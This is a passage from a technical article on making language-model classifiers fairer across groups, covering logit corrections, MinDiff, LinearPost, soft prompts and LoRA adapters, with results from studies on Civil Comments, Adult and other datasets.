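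Suppose the model gives Yes a log probability of −0.6 and No a log probability of −1.0. The logit is 0.4 and the toxicity probability is 0.60, so the classifier flags the comment at a threshold of 0.5. Adding a correction of −0.9 lowers the logit to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the comment stays up. A comment that the model rated as clearly toxic would still be flagged, because the same correction would lower a logit of 3 only to 2.1, and the probability from 0.95 to 0.89.

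The deployer trains T by minimising a loss with two parts:

loss = distance from the original predictions + λ × disparity

For classification, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the corrected probability equals the original and grows as they move apart. The disparity can be any penalty a developer might add to ordinary training, such as the MMD term in MinDiff. Fairness regularisation can therefore still be applied while the language model stays frozen, because the penalty acts on the parameters of the add-on, T.

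The six comments from the previous section show the effect. There, raising λ changed none of a prompted model's scores. Now let T be as simple as possible, a single number that it adds to the logit of every comment that mentions group 1. This is the result for −0.9:

| Comment | Original score | Corrected score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, harmless | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Group 0, harmless | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
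| Group 1, harmless | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.089 |
| Group 1, harmless | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.100 |
| Group 0, toxic | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Group 1, toxic | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.076 |

The disparity, again the squared difference between the average scores of harmless comments, falls from 0.09 to 0.009, while the average divergence rises from 0 to 0.044. At λ = 2.5 the total loss falls from 0.225 to 0.067, and T = −0.9 is close to the best value. At λ = 1 the best value is about −0.6. The deployer can therefore again use λ to adjust the trade-off between disparity and divergence, even though the model cannot be trained. But T cannot distinguish harmless comments from toxic ones here, so it also lowers the score of the toxic comment about group 1 in the table. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier would now miss that comment.

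Only the penalty part of the loss needs labelled comments. The other part, the distance, just compares the new predictions with the old ones, so the deployer can compute it on any unlabelled text.

### When a correction matches retraining

It may seem that adjusting a finished model must work less well than training a fair one. Ţifrea and colleagues proved that for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, the two can be equivalent. Linear regression shows why. If the original model is the least-squares fit, the average squared error of any other linear model splits into two parts:

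error of new model = error of original model + average squared distance between their predictions

Because the original model's error is fixed, minimising "error plus penalty" gives the same answer as minimising "distance from the original model plus penalty" at every value of λ, so both produce the same trade-off curve. The same holds for logistic regression, with cross-entropy as the error and KL divergence as the distance.

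The proof requires the original model to fit the task's labels as well as its form allows. A trained logistic regression roughly meets this condition, but a prompted model does not, because it has never been fitted to those labels. Staying close to its predictions therefore does not ensure accuracy. If the model wrongly flags sarcasm in comments about every group, the loss does not penalize T for leaving that error in place.

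For more complex trained models, the evidence is experimental. Ţifrea and colleagues added a linear correction to a three-layer neural network and matched the trade-off curves of several in-processing methods on Adult, COMPAS and other datasets. Their method is faster because each new value of λ requires a new correction but no retraining of the network. Tracing the MinDiff curve on Adult took 85.4 minutes with retraining and 11.7 minutes with corrections, including the time to train the original network.

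The correction had a clearer advantage when few people had group labels. In that setting, MinDiff barely outperformed a crude baseline on Adult that randomly replaces some predictions with the favourable outcome. The network overfitted the penalty on the few examples with group labels, and stopping training early to prevent this made it worse at predicting income. With a correction, the developer can train the network fully on all the data and control overfitting only in the small add-on. This matters for deployers of language models, who seldom have many group labels.

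The same study compared the method with FairProjection, a strong group-aware method from 2022, using random forests as the original models. The correction reduced violations of equalized odds by a further 53% on Adult and 37% on COMPAS, while increasing prediction error by at most 2%. One reason is that a group-aware rule treats people in the same group alike if they have the same score, while a correction can use the rest of the record. On Adult, T's output varied with marital status and family relationship even among people of the same sex, and both features help to predict income. Although the method doesn't need a group label, T's output also varied with sex, as it must to narrow a gap between men and women.

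*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) supports the general approach with a different penalty. The method trains an additive offset adversarially, and the paper reports almost the same trade-off as full adversarial training on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. None of these experiments used a prompted language model.

### The PaLM 2 experiment

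Atwood and colleagues applied the correction to prompted models and compared it with MinDiff and with fairness instructions. They used Civil Comments and PaLM 2 S, a smaller model in Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family. A comment counted as toxic, or as mentioning a group, if at least one annotator said it was or did. The prompt listed what "toxic" covers, such as threats, insults and identity attacks.

They measured fairness by the false positive ratio between each group and the majority group in its category, which for religion is Christians. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Before any intervention, the ratios were as follows:

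| Category | Group mentioned | Prompted classifier | Embedding-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Muslim | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Religion | Jewish | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Religion | Other religion | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| Religion | Hindu | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Religion | Buddhist | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Gender | Transgender | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Gender | Female | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Gender | Other gender | 0.57 | 0.85 |
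| Race or ethnicity | Black | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Race or ethnicity | Latino | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Race or ethnicity | Other | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Sexual orientation | Gay or lesbian | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Sexual orientation | Bisexual | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Sexual orientation | Other | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The prompted classifier flagged harmless comments less often for eight of the 15 minority groups than for the majority they were compared with. Training a classifier on the activations moved ten of the ratios further from 1, some upwards and some downwards. The table has no margins of error, and the ratios for rarely mentioned groups could shift considerably by chance.

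The introduction to the June 2024 version attributes the ratios of 2.24 and 1.71 to few-shot prompting, but the method section and the table attribute them to the classifier trained on activations. The paper describes no separate few-shot experiment, so the ratios are weak evidence that demonstrations in a prompt widen the gap.

The researchers then tried to reduce the two largest ratios, for comments that mention Muslims and Jewish people, in three ways.

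Atwood and colleagues tested fairness instructions by adding one of three sentences to the prompt. The most general was "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision". Another asked for fairness in decisions about comments that mention religion, and the most specific named the group, such as Jewish people. They conclude that the sentences had little or no effect on fairness, though the two less specific ones sometimes improved performance slightly.

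The paper's introduction states that prompting could not reduce the gap and that false positive rates for Muslims and Jewish people remained about 40% above the rate for Christians. That figure is close to the original 48% for Jewish people but would be a large improvement on the original 89% for Muslims. The claim that instructions did nothing is therefore better supported for Jewish people than for Muslims.

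Adding the MinDiff penalty while training the embedding-based classifier, with different values of λ, improved fairness without much loss of AUC. This generally gave a better trade-off between the two than correcting the same classifier after training.

A correction trained with the KL divergence and the MMD penalty, then added to the logit, narrowed the gap with little loss of AUC for both the prompted classifier and the embedding-based one. For the prompted classifier, it clearly outperformed the instructions.

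MinDiff's lead on the embedding-based classifier is surprising, because that classifier is a logistic regression, for which the two methods should in theory be equivalent. The theorem assumes that both methods minimise their loss exactly and that the correction has the same form as the original classifier. Real training may violate either assumption. Atwood and colleagues do not explain the lead, which could also be specific to the one dataset and model family tested.

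It is unclear whether any of these classifiers is good enough to use. Atwood and colleagues acknowledge that theirs performed worse than the much cheaper models released with the dataset in 2019, but they assumed that language models would improve enough to justify the expense.

### Correcting a model without seeing inside it

In the main experiment, the correction took PaLM 2's activations as its input, which a deployer with access only to token scores would not have. Atwood and colleagues therefore also tried representing each comment with a public Google text-embedding model, which is unconnected to PaLM 2 and turns any text into a list of 128 numbers. The trade-off was only slightly worse, so the method needs the language model's token scores but not its activations.

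This also makes it possible to move a correction from one model to another. The researchers trained one on the scores of PaLM 2 S and added it, unchanged, to the scores of the larger PaLM 2 L. It still reduced the gap, but it lowered performance more than it had on PaLM 2 S. A deployer could save money by collecting the training scores from a smaller model.

The transfer presumably worked because both models over-flagged similar comments. They came from the same company and model family, which is a favourable case. If the second model had no gap, the correction would create one in the opposite direction. The same risk arises when a vendor updates a model behind an unchanged interface. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024), which combines the outputs of several black-box classifiers into a fairer one, warns that significant updates to them may require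 retraining. A deployer who relies on a correction should at least measure the gap again after each update.

### Two abstracts for one study

The abstracts of the study's two versions seem to contradict each other. In June 2024, Atwood and colleagues wrote that some classical approaches, such as regularisation, "do not carry over" to classifiers built by prompting. The December 2024 version, *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, which appeared at an ICLR 2025 workshop, concludes that adaptations of classical methods "remain effective".

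Both statements are true because they are about different methods. The June abstract is about adding a penalty to the prompted classifier itself, which has no parameters to adjust. The December abstract is about adapted methods that first add parameters, either in a small classifier on the activations or in a correction to the scores. The penalty is the same MMD term in every case. The June version already contained the results that support the December wording, so the abstracts differ in what the researchers chose to emphasise.

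Atwood and colleagues also softened their assessment of prompting between the June and December versions. The June abstract presents prompting as a new opportunity, but the paper then concludes that prompt-based methods are not effective for group fairness. The December abstract states that such methods need further exploration, which fits the evidence better because the study tested three handwritten sentences. Atwood and colleagues did not search for better prompts or let the model reason before answering, and they expected that larger models might respond more to instructions.

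The claim that the adapted methods "remain effective" is also broader than its evidence, which comes from one model family, one fairness criterion and one English dataset. These methods used about 400,000 labelled comments, while the instructions used none. The comparison can therefore guide a deployer with plenty of labels, but it doesn't show whether a correction trained on 500 comments would beat a well-chosen instruction.

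### Tests on other models

Later studies cover parts of this experiment with newer models. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) examined the disparities and found that every commercial moderation service it tested over-flagged speech about certain groups, including Muslims and Jewish people, the two groups with the highest ratios on PaLM 2. These services are ready-made classifiers, so the pattern is not limited to prompted models.

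It also persists in recent prompted models. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a written policy and asked it to classify social media posts as hate speech, merely offensive or normal. Of the posts that mentioned a protected group but were not hate speech, the model labelled 41% as hate speech. The rate was 58% for posts about Islam and 14% for posts about women. These two rates are based on only 19 and 29 posts respectively, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

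Their remedy was a set of ten rules, which another model wrote after studying errors on 480 labelled posts. The rules lowered the overall false positive rate to 17%. Like the correction for PaLM 2, they worked on models they had not been tuned for, and cut the rate on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from 55% to 26%. However, the rates still differed between groups. With the rules, Flash-Lite's rate was 0% for posts about women, 21% for posts about Islam and 35% for posts about people of African descent. On a second dataset, where the model had mostly missed hate speech, the rules raised the false positive rate from 7% to 19%, though on only 27 posts.

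The results show that a prompt built with labelled data can be far more useful than one that simply asks the model to be fair. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a more elaborate prompting method narrows the gaps between groups.

A different kind of test raises doubts about what the false positive ratios measure. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four recent models sentences that differed only in the name of the group, and the differences in false positives largely vanished. Most of the apparent bias against some groups came from reclaimed slurs, which the test suite contains only for those groups.

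Real comments about Muslims and Christians differ in more than one word, so the ratio of 1.89 on Civil Comments probably reflects both the model's reaction to the group and differences in what people write about it. Equal opportunity includes both, and the harm to people whose comments are removed is the same either way, but the cause affects the choice of correction. If reclaimed slurs or heated but harmless arguments cause most of the errors, a correction that uses the whole comment can target them, whereas a higher threshold for every comment about the group also lets more abuse through.

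That last risk is real for some groups. Two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Equal opportunity, as researchers apply it to toxicity, does not measure missed abuse. A deployer who lowers the scores of comments about women to equalise false positives could therefore widen this gap without changing the fairness figure.

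Xian and colleagues ran the closest later test of the methods themselves. They adapted the toxicity prompt from the PaLM 2 study, used it on Civil Comments with Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, and again compared false positive rates across religions. They found that classical algorithms, applied to the outputs of these models, generally gave better trade-offs than no intervention. This is not a full replication, because they did not test fairness instructions or the additive correction.

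MinDiff on a model's activations, the best method in the earlier PaLM 2 study, did less well for Xian and colleagues. On Civil Comments it gave high accuracy but a poor trade-off where the disparity was low. This may be because they trained on only 20,000 comments, about a twentieth as many as the PaLM 2 study. A classifier that takes thousands of activations as input overfits easily when it has few examples. In their experiments, classifiers that used only the model's answers as input did better.

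## Training a fair classifier on a closed model's answers

Those last results come from a framework in which a small classifier makes the decision using the language model's answers. Xian and colleagues ask the model several questions about each case, record the token scores of its answers, and train the classifier on those scores. Because the classifier has its own parameters and training objective, deployers can apply a fairness penalty, a constraint or a post-processing method to it even when the vendor hides the language model's weights and activations. Atwood and colleagues had trained with MinDiff only on activations, which vendors of closed models do not share.

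### Which questions to ask

A deployer could ask a model countless questions about a loan applicant. Fairness theory reduces the choice to the person's label and group.

Approving an applicant has two effects that matter here. It may be a mistake, and the chance of that depends on how likely the applicant is to repay. It also raises the approval rate of the applicant's group. If the lender does not know the group, the approval raises each group's expected rate in proportion to the probability that the applicant belongs to it. Two applicants with the same probabilities are therefore interchangeable, however different their records look. The most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness criterion needs only these quantities:

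- P(Y | x), the probability of each label given the input x
- P(A | x), the probability of each group, for demographic parity
- P(A, Y | x), the probability of each combination of group and label, for equal opportunity and equalized odds, which compare people with the same true label

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, proved a version of this for yes-or-no tasks. They showed that the best fair classifier is a simple modification of the best unconstrained one. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the best classifier for cases in which the decision may not use the sensitive attribute. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, extended the result to tasks with many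 labels and to overlapping groups. Their method, LinearPost, chooses the label y with the lowest value of

P(Y ≠ y | x) + Σ P(group k | x) × w(y, k)

The first term is the probability that y is wrong. The second is a fairness adjustment summed over the groups. If group k receives label y too rarely, the weight w(y, k) is negative, which makes the label more likely for anyone who probably belongs to that group. LinearPost finds the weights by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly.

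For demographic parity on a yes-or-no task, the rule becomes a threshold that moves from person to person:

predict 1 if P(Y = 1 | x) ≥ Σ P(A = a | x) × t(a)

Here t(a) is the threshold for someone who certainly belongs to group a. For everyone else, the threshold is an average of the groups' thresholds, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each group.

### From three questions to four numbers

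For the Adult data, Xian and colleagues delete sex and race from each record and then proceed as follows.

1. They ask the model whether the person's income is above $50,000, as a multiple-choice question, and read the token scores of the two answers.
2. They ask for the person's sex twice, once adding that the income is above $50,000 and once that it is not.
3. They combine the scores into an estimate for each of the four combinations of sex and income.
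4. They calibrate the estimates by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the true combination from them on labelled records.
5. They train a fair classifier on the four calibrated probabilities, using the same labelled records.

Suppose the model gives a record a probability of 0.6 for a high income. It gives a probability of 0.7 that the person is a man if the income is high, and 0.5 if it is low. The four features are products of these numbers:

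| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| Low income | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

The researchers do this with logarithms, so they add instead of multiplying:

feature(a, y) = score of a given y − log Σ exp(scores of all groups given y) + score of y

The middle term makes the group probabilities under each label add up to 1, since the model may have put some probability on other tokens.

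The calibration step is necessary because nobody has fitted the model's answers to the task. If the model assigns a probability of 0.42 to "man with a high income" for many records, but only 30% of those records belong to such men, the logistic regression lowers the probability. Calibration also makes the exact wording of the questions less important, and Xian and colleagues put little effort into refining their prompts.

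Suppose calibration leaves the four numbers unchanged. The probability that the person is a man is then 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.62. If LinearPost set the thresholds for demographic parity at 0.65 for men and 0.20 for women, this person's threshold is 0.62 × 0.65 + 0.38 × 0.20, or about 0.48. The probability of a high income is 0.6, so the classifier predicts a high income. If the record listed the person as a man, the threshold would rise to 0.65, but the probability of a high income would rise to 0.42 / 0.62, or about 0.68. A group-aware rule with the same thresholds would therefore also predict a high income.

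### Why the question about group depends on the label

It would be simpler to ask for the person's sex once and use the likelier answer. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) contains an example in which this goes badly wrong. It has six equally common kinds of people:

| Has the feature | Group | Deserves approval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | Yes |
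| Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Yes | 1 | No |
| No | 1 | Yes |
| No | 0 | Yes |
| No | 0 | No |

Suppose a classifier approves everyone who has the feature and rejects everyone else. It satisfies equal opportunity because half of the deserving people in each group have the feature. But two-thirds of the people with the feature belong to group 1, and two-thirds of those without it belong to group 0, so the best single guess is that everyone with the feature is in group 1 and everyone else is in group 0. If we replace the true groups with these guesses, the true positive rate is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0, the largest possible gap.

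Probabilities are better than guesses, but a single probability for the group is not enough. Multiplying the probability of each group by the probability of each label treats the two as independent and gives estimated true positive rates of 2/3 and 1/3. Using the joint probabilities of group and label gives the correct value of 1/2 for both. We can get these joint probabilities by asking about the group under each possible label.

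The number of questions grows with the number of labels, and Bias in Bios would need 29 per biography. Xian and colleagues ask only two, one about the person's occupation and one about their sex, and treat the answers as independent. This is reasonable when the text nearly always reveals the group, because the label then adds almost no information about it. They make the same assumption for Civil Comments, where a comment can mention several religions, and ask about each of five religions separately.

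### The experiments

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, without demonstrations in the prompts. None of the classifiers received the sensitive attribute as a separate input.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Training examples | Features from the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 2,000 | 4 |
| ACS Income | Race, five categories | 10,000 | 10 |
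| COMPAS | Race, two categories | 2,000 | 4 |
| Bias in Bios | Sex | 20,000 | 56 |
| Civil Comments | Religions mentioned, five | 20,000 | 64 |

They trained the small classifier with three methods: Reductions (the constraint method of Agarwal and colleagues), MinDiff and LinearPost. Reductions handles only yes-or-no tasks, so they did not use it on Bias in Bios. In earlier tests on conventional classifiers, Xian and Zhao found that LinearPost usually reached lower disparity than Reductions or adversarial training, although those two could reach higher accuracy. They attribute this mainly to easier optimisation, since its linear program can be solved exactly, while adversarial training is unstable.

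To compare trade-off curves, Xian and colleagues scored each one by the area between it and the accuracy of a classifier that gives everyone the most common label. They gave more weight to the part of the curve where disparity is low. A score of 1 would mean perfect accuracy with no disparity.

The framework worked with all four models on all five datasets, and stronger models tended to score higher. For the three open models, the researchers could also train classifiers on the activations. Classifiers trained on the answers scored higher than these, and sometimes higher than classifiers trained on the original columns of the table. This is encouraging for users of closed models, because a few token scores contained most of the information needed for a fair classifier.

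Much of the advantage over activations comes from the overfitting described earlier, since Adult has only 2,000 training records and Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations for each one. Deployers with access to the activations might narrow the gap by compressing them before training.

### How much data changes the ranking

Xian and colleagues then varied the number of training records on Adult from 100 to 20,000, using LinearPost and the two Llama models. With fewer than about 1,000 records, the model's answers gave the best trade-off. With more, the original table, which has 97 features after processing, did better than the answers. With the most data, the activations did best. The 8B and 70B models' activations performed almost identically.

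The classifier trained on the model's answers does better at first because it has only four inputs and so needs few examples. Its performance soon levels off because four numbers cannot contain everything useful in the record. In theory, those numbers are guaranteed to suffice only if the model's probabilities are the best possible. The classifier trained on activations later does better, which shows that the probabilities were not the best possible.

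On a tabular dataset like Adult, the language model is therefore worth using mainly when labels are scarce. With several thousand labelled records, deployers can do as well or better by training a conventional fair classifier on the columns, at far lower cost. Text has no ready-made columns, so the classifier has to be trained on either the language model's answers or its activations.

The evidence for the small-data advantage comes from only one dataset, which has been public since the 1990s, so the models may have seen its records during training. It covers only demographic parity and equalized odds, because the results for equal opportunity were too noisy to interpret. The researchers also used 5,000 more labelled records to select the best classifiers on each curve, even when they trained on only 100. They did this for all three kinds of input, so the comparison between them is fair,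 but a deployer with only 100 labelled records in total should expect worse results.

### Leaving out the question about group

Asking a model to guess people's sex or race is the most uncomfortable part of the method, and a later section covers its ethics and legality. Xian and colleagues tested whether these guesses are necessary by training the fair classifiers on the label scores alone, which usually made the trade-off worse. On a yes-or-no task, the classifier's input is then essentially one number, such as the probability of a high income. It must treat a man and a woman with the same probability alike, so it cannot raise the rate of high-income predictions for one group without raising it for people with similar probabilities in the other.

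On three datasets, however, leaving out the question did no harm and sometimes helped slightly. On COMPAS, the model was poor at guessing race, so its guesses added little. A logistic regression on all its answers identified the defendant's race with a balanced accuracy (the share identified correctly in each group, averaged across groups) of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

On Bias in Bios, a logistic regression on the 28 occupation scores predicted the person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.88, and 0.996 when the answers about sex were included. Leaving out the question about sex therefore did not remove that information from the classifier's inputs. The third exception was Civil Comments, for which Xian and colleagues give no specific explanation.

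### How accurate the guesses must be

Xian and Zhao showed that if LinearPost's label probabilities are wrong but its group probabilities are right, the classifier loses accuracy but still meets the fairness limit. Wrong group probabilities can reduce both accuracy and fairness, and the worst-case loss of accuracy is larger when the fairness limit is stricter. With an error of 0.05 in the group probabilities, by Xian and Zhao's measure, that loss is 2.5 times as large at a permitted disparity of 0.05 as at 0.20.

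However, the group probabilities only need to be calibrated, meaning right on average, rather than correct about each individual. Of the people the model gives a 70% chance of being women, 70% should be women, and this should hold separately at each level of the label score. LinearPost can then satisfy the criterion exactly, even if many of the probabilities are far from 0 or 1. In Xian and Zhao's experiments, calibration often improved fairness or accuracy, but not on every dataset or with every type of classifier.

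Calibration can also go out of date. If a lender calibrates the guesses on applicants from one region and then expands to another, the same answers may correspond to different shares of women. Xian (2025) warns in *A post-processing framework for group fairness* that miscalibrated guesses may invalidate the fairness guarantees, and proposes recalibrating to the new population. A lender that later decides to approve more people must also recompute the weights, because moving the threshold does not preserve fairness.

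All this requires a sample in which each case has both a task label and a group label. LinearPost can set its weights on unlabelled cases, but training or calibrating the probabilities requires both labels. The main difficulty is getting enough cases from rare groups. If a group makes up 1% of 1,000 examples, the deployer has only ten cases for calibrating that group's probabilities across all task labels.

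Combining several sensitive attributes makes this worse. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the best classifier still depends on each person's probabilities of belonging to the groups. But two sexes, five racial categories and two labels give 20 combinations, and each added attribute multiplies that number.

### Which commercial models return token scores

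The framework needs token scores, which several vendors no longer provide for their newest models. OpenAI still offers the version of GPT-4o used in the experiments, and its developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists that version without a shutdown date.

In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers working with newer models to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two provide no log probabilities.

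Turning reasoning off may not be enough to get the scores of alternative tokens, judging by reports on earlier models in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, users could get the score of the token the model wrote, but requests for two or more alternatives failed. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still gave an error. The written token's score is nearly enough for a question with two answers, because the other answer gets most of the remaining probability, but it is not enough for a question with five racial categories.

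Google offered token scores and later withdrew them. Dong (2025) announced the scores for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no scores, and was told this was intended for all Gemini 3 models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer who was using Gemini as a classifier reported that the scores had disappeared from one day to the next, which would have stopped a fair classifier built on them from working.

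Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface does not return token log probabilities for Claude models. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of Anthropic's guide to the interface, lists that field as always empty.

Deployers who need dependable token scores can run an open model themselves. If they want to use one of the strongest closed models, they usually have to estimate the probabilities from the text it generates.

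### Sampling and stated confidence

Xian and colleagues mention repeated sampling and stated confidence as substitutes for token scores. The Adult task has three questions, so sampling each answer ten times takes 30 queries per person, or 60,000 for a training set of 2,000 people. The estimates are still rough. If the true probability is 0.6, the standard error is 0.15 with ten repetitions and 0.05 with 100. An answer that never appears gets a probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so the deployer must add a small amount to every count.

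OpenAI also tells developers to remove the temperature setting, which controls randomness, whenever reasoning is on. Deployers can still ask GPT-6 Astra the same question repeatedly, but they cannot make its answers more varied. If they ask ten times and get the same answer each time, they cannot tell whether the model's probability of giving that answer was 0.90 or 0.99.

Stated confidence requires fewer queries, because one query can cover all four combinations of sex and income. Calibration can correct figures that are consistently too high, but it cannot separate people who receive the same figure. This approach therefore works only if the stated figures vary with the strength of the evidence.

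Without sampling or stated confidence, the deployer has only three binary answers per person, which sort everyone into at most eight types. The small classifier can then only assign each type a decision or a probability of each decision. Xian and colleagues did not test either method, so it is unknown how well the framework would perform on models that return only text.

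## Regularisation where part of the model is still trained

A deployer who holds a language model's weights can freeze most of the model, train a small part, and add the classical fairness penalty to that part's loss. The trainable part may be a classifier on top of the model, a few dozen vectors in the prompt, or an adapter inside the layers. A company that builds language models can also constrain the reward model it uses to train them.

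### A classifier on frozen activations

The MinDiff penalty worked well on a logistic regression over PaLM 2's activations, with about 400,000 comments. Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026) had far less data in *FAIR_XAI*, where they predicted depression from 275 interviews. They used a frozen vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to turn the transcripts into activations, combined these with measurements of voice and face, and trained a small classifier on the result. Their penalty was high when a feature both mattered for the prediction and correlated with gender. At both penalty strengths they tried, the classifier predicted "not depressed" for everyone.

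This classifier found no positive cases, but it scored well on accuracy and on the gap in true positive rates between men and women. Its accuracy was 0.696, because 39 of the 56 people in the test set were not depressed, and the gap was zero, because the true positive rate was zero for both groups. Without the penalty, classifiers on the same combined features had accuracies of 0.607 and 0.625 and gaps of 0.306 and 0.106. A deployer who compared only accuracy and the gap would have picked the collapsed version. The F1 score reveals the failure, because it is zero when a classifier finds no positive cases.

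### Soft prompts

A language model converts each token of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer. A soft prompt is a set of these vectors adjusted directly by training, so they need not correspond to any words. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, a soft prompt of 50 vectors has 204,800 trainable numbers. The model's own weights stay fixed, but the deployer still needs access to them because the gradient must pass back through every layer to reach the prompt.

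Cherepanova and colleagues tested soft prompts in the same setup as three methods that later sections cover: optimised instructions, selected demonstrations and revised answers. The four tabular tasks were predicting income on Adult, credit risk on a German dataset, and both income and public health coverage in 2018 census data from New York State. Sex was the sensitive attribute and appeared in the records, so the decisions were group-aware. Each record had nine or ten columns, and the prompt also described typical cases, for example that high earners are more often married and in managerial jobs. GPT-4 wrote these descriptions from clusters of training records. Each test set had 1,000 records, except the German one, which was half of that dataset.

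The study assumes a deployer with almost no labels. The researchers kept 50 labelled examples for comparing the accuracy of different versions of a prompt, so each accuracy estimate has a standard error of about six percentage points. They measured fairness by the demographic parity ratio on the test set and looked for versions with a ratio of at least 0.9. Because they chose versions by their test-set ratios, the reported ratios are probably somewhat better than they would be for new applicants.

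To tune the soft prompt, they started from the embeddings of the task instructions and used 1,000 training records, with the model's own earlier answers as labels. The loss for each batch was

loss = cross-entropy on the model's own answers + 0.5 × |average P(positive) for women − average P(positive) for men|

These are the results for Mistral 7B, with the equalized odds ratio as a second check. For both ratios, 1 means equality.

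| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Parity ratio before | Parity ratio after | Equalized odds ratio before | Equalized odds ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| German credit | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| ACS Coverage | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| ACS Income | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

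The penalty clearly worked on the two datasets with the largest disparities, but it reduced accuracy. On Adult, an accuracy of 0.75 is about what a classifier would get by predicting a low income for everyone. On ACS Coverage, the tuned model was less accurate than a set of decision trees that the researchers trained on 50 labelled records with a fairness constraint. The trees reached an accuracy of 0.63, although their parity ratio was only 0.81. On ACS Income, the ratio did not improve. Small differences in these ratios mean little, because with about 330 women among 1,000 Adult records and a positive rate of 25% for both sexes, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.1.

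Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that the poor trade-off may come from sensitivity to the training settings or from using the model's own answers as labels. The second explanation is plausible because those answers contain the disparity. Mistral's original answers on Adult had a parity ratio of 0.36, so half of the loss trained the soft prompt to reproduce the gap that the other half was meant to close. Ţifrea and colleagues face the same conflict when they add a correction to a finished model's scores, but they varied the weight λ to find a good compromise, whereas Cherepanova and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.5.

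The training batches may have added to the problem. The researchers filled them with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so the penalty compared women and men in a sample with a far higher share of high earners than the real population. Equal averages in that sample don't guarantee equal rates among actual applicants.

Tuning soft prompts took about 120 GPU-hours per model and dataset. Searching over written instructions took 35 and gave a better trade-off, so soft prompts look like a fallback for smaller open models.

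The equalized odds ratio improved on all four datasets, although the penalty did not target it. A deployer can't count on untargeted metrics improving. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), adversarial training of a conventional classifier on the Adult dataset reduced the demographic parity difference between the sexes from 0.181 to 0.048 at almost the same accuracy, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.096 to 0.218.

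### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, trains a small addition to the weights inside the model. A layer multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

output = W x + (α / r) × B A x

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales what is added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

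A fairness penalty is added to the loss as it is for a conventional classifier, with the model's probability of Yes as the score, but the gradient updates only A and B. This method can't be used through a vendor's fine-tuning service that accepts examples but not a custom loss.

Even a very small adapter can be trained on a difference between groups. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes one with 5,888 parameters in a single layer of a 12-billion-parameter model that decides on mortgage applications from text. The adapter is meant to expose latent racial bias, so its loss is designed to create a gap. One term pushes the approval probability for applicants with Black names towards 0. A second term, with eight times the weight, keeps the probability for the same applications with White names unchanged. If the first term instead pulled the two probabilities together, the adapter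 would be a fairness intervention. It would target the counterfactual test rather than group fairness, because the training compares pairs of applications that differ in the name.

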